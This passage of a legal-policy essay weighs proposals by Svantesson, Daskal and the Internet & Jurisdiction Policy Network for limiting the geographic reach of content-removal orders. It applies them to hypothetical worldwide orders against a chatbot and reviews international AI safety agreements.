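Svantesson offers judges ten principles. He thinks a worldwide order can be justified but should never be a judge's starting point. The more an order affects people abroad, especially their basic rights, the stronger the case for limiting it. The judge should also consider how hard the order is to obey, how long it lasts and whether a milder measure would be enough. A worldwide order saves the claimant from suing in several countries, but he doesn't think efficiency can justify one court deciding a dispute about speech for everyone else. He also wants judges to ask what would happen if every country took the same approach.

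His most practical suggestion is a rule of thumb in which the judge asks whether a reasonable person would legitimately mind a random stranger seeing the material. Most people would mind a stranger seeing sexual pictures of them, wherever the stranger lives. Old news about someone's debts, the subject of the *Google Spain* case, matters mainly when the reader knows that person or might do business with them. The rule is easy to apply to private life but harder to apply to politics, because people in one country may be sincerely offended that strangers abroad can read insults to their king. The answer then depends on whether their objection is legitimate, and countries disagree about that.

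Daskal also begins with a local order. A claimant can get a worldwide one by showing a strong interest that a local order would not protect, as long as the order respects free speech, including other people's right to receive information. She tried this on real cases:

- Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek would get an order for Austria only, because the Facebook post was crude political speech and even European countries disagree about defamation.
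- Nobody would get worldwide delisting under the right to be forgotten, whatever the facts, because too few countries accept the right.
- Equustek could have its worldwide order if Datalink really had stolen its trade secrets, since nobody has a right to buy goods made that way.
- The claimant in the 2017 Australian case against Twitter might get one too, if the posts contained financial information that somebody had obtained by fraud.

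Daskal admits that her test is vague, but she answers that courts already make comparable judgments about foreign law. That is true, but the Italian and French courts started from the same CJEU ruling on delisting and reached opposite results.

The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network brings together governments, companies, academics and civil-society groups. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Geographic Scope of Content Restrictions* (2020) proposes that decisions should "preserve the broadest availability of legitimate content". To apply this, the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Cross-border Content Moderation* (2021) sorts material by how far countries agree about it:

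1. Every country bans it and draws the line in much the same place, as with child sexual abuse material.
2. Every country bans it but they draw the line in different places, as with defamation.
3. Only some countries ban it, and the others accept that they do, as with Holocaust denial.
4. Only some countries ban it, and others think that no country should, as with laws against certain sexual orientations.

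A company should normally obey a local law by blocking only in that country, and should not block at all if the demand clearly violates international human rights standards. It should act worldwide only in exceptional cases, where countries strongly agree.

After two more years of discussion, the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Geographic Scope of Content Restrictions* (2022) added the precondition that the country issuing the order must have given the case a fair process that meets international standards. The brief records a discussion among experts and does not bind their organizations, but it clearly rejects two rules that governments have relied on. Under its approach, a country could not order worldwide removal just because someone posted the material there, which is roughly what Justice Singh did in India. A company's home state also could not impose its own law on lawful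 foreign posts just because the company is based there.

### A strict border and an open-ended market condition

A simpler rule would limit every order to the country that issued it. Companies could still choose to remove material worldwide, but no court could make them. This rule would prevent one country from censoring the rest and would be easy for judges to apply. The Network's 2022 brief reports another argument that fits this view: if experts even list the circumstances that justify a worldwide order, repressive governments may use the list as cover.

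Daskal rejects the strict rule for three reasons. The rule treats an order to hide dissent like an order to remove stolen credit card numbers. It lets companies decide whether to do anything outside the country. And it may make local censorship easier, because a company that has to hide a post in only one country has less reason to fight the order. The last point is plausible, since Meta says it strongly opposes worldwide demands but hid 23 pages and profiles in Vietnam when the government there asked.

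The opposite view is that a country may set any condition on companies that want to sell there, including conditions on what they do elsewhere. Supporters argue that if a state can shut a company out, it can also let the company in on terms, and a company that dislikes the terms can leave.

Two leaders asked for such conditions at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted her government to be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale". French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety, before getting access to markets.

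Mottley's condition is local, since Barbados would be cutting off its own supply. Macron's goes further because the Paris Call covers how companies train and test their models, wherever they do it. There is good reason for this, since a provider can't make a model safe for France alone if the same weights serve everybody. But that reason doesn't justify a condition on what the chatbot tells users in Canada, because France could leave those answers alone without any risk to people in France.

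A weakness of the market argument is that it treats the matter as a bargain between a state and a company, when readers in other countries have no part in it and lose something if the company accepts. The argument also favors big markets. A provider would be much more willing to leave Barbados than the EU, so the countries with the most customers would set the conditions for the rest.

### Questions the proposals share

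The proposals give different weight to much the same questions:

1. How widely do countries condemn the material or conduct?
2. Would a local measure work?
3. How closely is the harm tied to the country making the order?
4. What would people elsewhere lose?
5. Can those people, or anyone speaking for them, be heard?

On the second question, the Network's toolkit advises courts to look closely at how much harm circumvention would cause before treating it as a reason for a worldwide order. The Australian and British Columbian regulators might have disliked this advice. It is based on the observation that most people never use tools to get around a block, and those who do tend to use them only now and then.

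The fifth question gets the least attention. Daskal expects the few cases that reach court to involve rich companies that will present all the interests at stake. That was partly true in Canada, where civil-liberties groups also took part. In Amsterdam, apparently nobody represented X's users outside Europe. A company argues for foreign users when their interests match its own. A judge could address this by inviting a submission from a civil-liberties group or a foreign government, or by giving the order an expiry date so that somebody has to justify it again.

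Daskal's test is hard to apply to chatbots because it assumes an order against particular posts or pages. She deliberately set aside orders to search for similar material and keep it off a service. She thinks courts should resist those orders, especially worldwide ones, because companies would block too much and software could not tell an insult from satire or from someone condemning the insult. Any order against a chatbot's future answers is an order of this kind, so her article, taken literally, counts against every worldwide order discussed in the next few paragraphs.

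But she was writing in 2019, and a language model can now make many of the distinctions she thought machines could not. Her objection still has force where the distinction is hard to make, as with political criticism, but much less where the provider only has to recognize one face.

### Four orders against a chatbot

Suppose a court or regulator in country A issues four separate worldwide orders against the provider in B. The table shows how far each would probably reach under the three proposals that start from a local order, leaving aside Daskal's objection to keep-off orders. These are inferences, since none of the proposals discusses chatbots. Under a strict border rule, all four orders would stop at A's border, and under the market-condition view, A could insist on worldwide compliance with all four.

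| The chatbot must not produce | Svantesson | Daskal | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of a named person without consent | Worldwide | Probably worldwide | Worldwide if enough countries agree |
| A false accusation against a resident of A | A, perhaps also places where she has dealings | A only | A, perhaps also countries with the same rules |
| Criticism of A's ruler | A at most | A at most | Possibly nowhere |
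| Instructions for a biological weapon | Worldwide | Worldwide | Worldwide if A's process is fair |

**Sexual images.** The case for a worldwide order is strong. A filter that applies only in A would not stop somebody in Brazil from making a sexual image of the woman and posting it where her colleagues can find it. She would also reasonably mind any stranger seeing it. The provider is directly involved in the dispute because its own system makes the image. People abroad would lose the ability to make sexual images of one particular person without her consent, which is hardly worth protecting.

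The Network's test is harder to satisfy. In its 2022 brief, the Network finds general support for worldwide restrictions only where countries demonstrably agree, and gives child abuse material as an example. Countries seem to agree less about tools for making sexual images of adults, as xAI's lawsuit in Minnesota suggests. A court could avoid some of that disagreement if its order named the woman and did not restrict the tool.

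In the **false accusation** case, the chatbot accuses a woman of taking bribes. The toolkit uses defamation as its example of something that every country bans but defines differently. Under Svantesson's rule of thumb, the accusation should matter to her mainly where people know her or might hire her, since a stranger in Peru who reads it will probably never meet her.

That suggests an order for a short list of countries, which neither a strict border rule nor a worldwide order allows. The brief offers some support for this, reporting an argument for a broader order when a victim would otherwise have to bring many cases that were "almost certain to yield the same legal result". If A and a neighboring country C have the same defamation law, a second lawsuit in C would waste her money. The result would be different in B, where the law permits the allegation, so A's court should not extend its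 order to B even though she is applying for jobs there.

Daskal's answer for Glawischnig-Piesczek rested partly on the political nature of the insult. If the woman in A holds no public office, that reason no longer applies, leaving only the disagreement between countries. That disagreement is probably still enough to keep the order local, but the case is closer than the Austrian one.

**Criticism of a ruler.** All three proposals reject a worldwide order. Svantesson mentions Chinese censorship of jokes comparing Xi Jinping to Winnie the Pooh as an example of how much laws vary. The proposals differ on what should happen inside A. A strict border rule would let the ruler block the chatbot's criticism at home, which is the main thing most rulers want. Under the Network's toolkit, the provider should refuse even a local block if the order clearly violates human rights standards.

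A test of geographic reach can limit the damage from a bad law, but people in the country that passed it still need someone to object to the law itself. The provider may be unwilling to do so if defying the law would mean losing that country's market.

This order also shows the main problem with the market-condition view, which would let every government make access to its customers conditional on a model saying nothing about that government anywhere in the world.

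A local filter on instructions for a biological weapon would be nearly useless, because an epidemic started in B can reach A within days. International agreement is also very broad, since nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing such weapons.

Two of the usual considerations give poor guidance here. Country A has no closer connection to the harm than any other country because the danger is to everyone, so a judge who counted the lack of a special connection against A's order would have to count it against every country's order. The 2022 brief also reports a view that worldwide restrictions are harder to justify under public law, which governments enforce, than in disputes between individuals. A ban on weapon instructions is public law, yet the case for applying it worldwide is at least as good as for any private claim.

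Countries all condemn the weapon, but they disagree about which information is dangerous. A vaccine researcher may ask questions that sound like an attacker's. As the order gets broader, it moves from the Network's first category towards its second.

The order can also burden many people abroad. Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000,000 questions about biology, of which only 10 come from people trying to make a weapon, and the filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. It then blocks about 10,000 harmless questions, and if 3 percent of users are in A, about 9,700 of those come from other countries. Preventing a pandemic may justify this, but most of the burden would fall on scientists outside A, so A has reason to define the banned instructions narrowly and to consult those scientists. In an emergency, it could make the order first and consult them soon afterwards.

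### Agreements between states

If governments agreed on common rules, a court in country A would not have to guess what country B would accept. Existing agreements and proposals contain a good deal about AI safety, but they do not settle conflicts between national orders.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Parties must ensure that AI systems are used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people have remedies when AI violates their rights. Each party does this mainly through its own law. Countries A and B could both join, and A could still protect the woman's reputation with a worldwide order while B protected its readers' access to the allegation. Parties must resolve disputes about the convention's meaning by negotiation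 or other peaceful means, but the convention has no rule for deciding which of two courts' conflicting orders a provider should follow.

Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported six countries and ten companies among the first signatories. By the Barbados summit two weeks later, Macron put the number at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed at the time of Stanciuc's report, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked force.

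The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by Government.nl, contains three promises that bear on worldwide orders. Signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize, but the declaration does not say whose standards count when two authorities disagree. Developers also promise to build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control. Such mechanisms make a worldwide shutdown easier, but the declaration does not say which government may ask for one, or whether a model that is dangerous in one country should be shut down in all of them. Policymakers recognize that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", but this concerns who pays for damage and leaves open who may give orders to prevent it.

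The declaration might still help in the biological weapon case. It calls for common methods of evaluating models, especially for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. If A and B tested a model the same way, they would be less likely to disagree about whether it was dangerous. The signatories also acknowledge that people can strip the safeguards from a model, a problem that an order to the provider of an open-weight model cannot solve.

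Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and that companies must be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). So far this is only a request to start talks, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The published outline does not address conflicting orders.

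Common baselines would mostly help where countries already agree. A judge in country A could learn from them that country B also wants chatbots to withhold weapon instructions, but not what B thinks about an accusation of bribery.

A smaller agreement might help more in ordinary cases. The Network's 2022 brief suggests that a group of countries with common rules could let restrictions apply across their combined territory. Countries without common rules could at least agree that before a court in A made an order affecting users in B, it would notify B's government and give it a few weeks to object. B's government could then speak for the employer in B, which none of the three texts provides for. This would do little to protect criticism of rulers, though, because two governments could agree not to object to each other's orders silencing critics.
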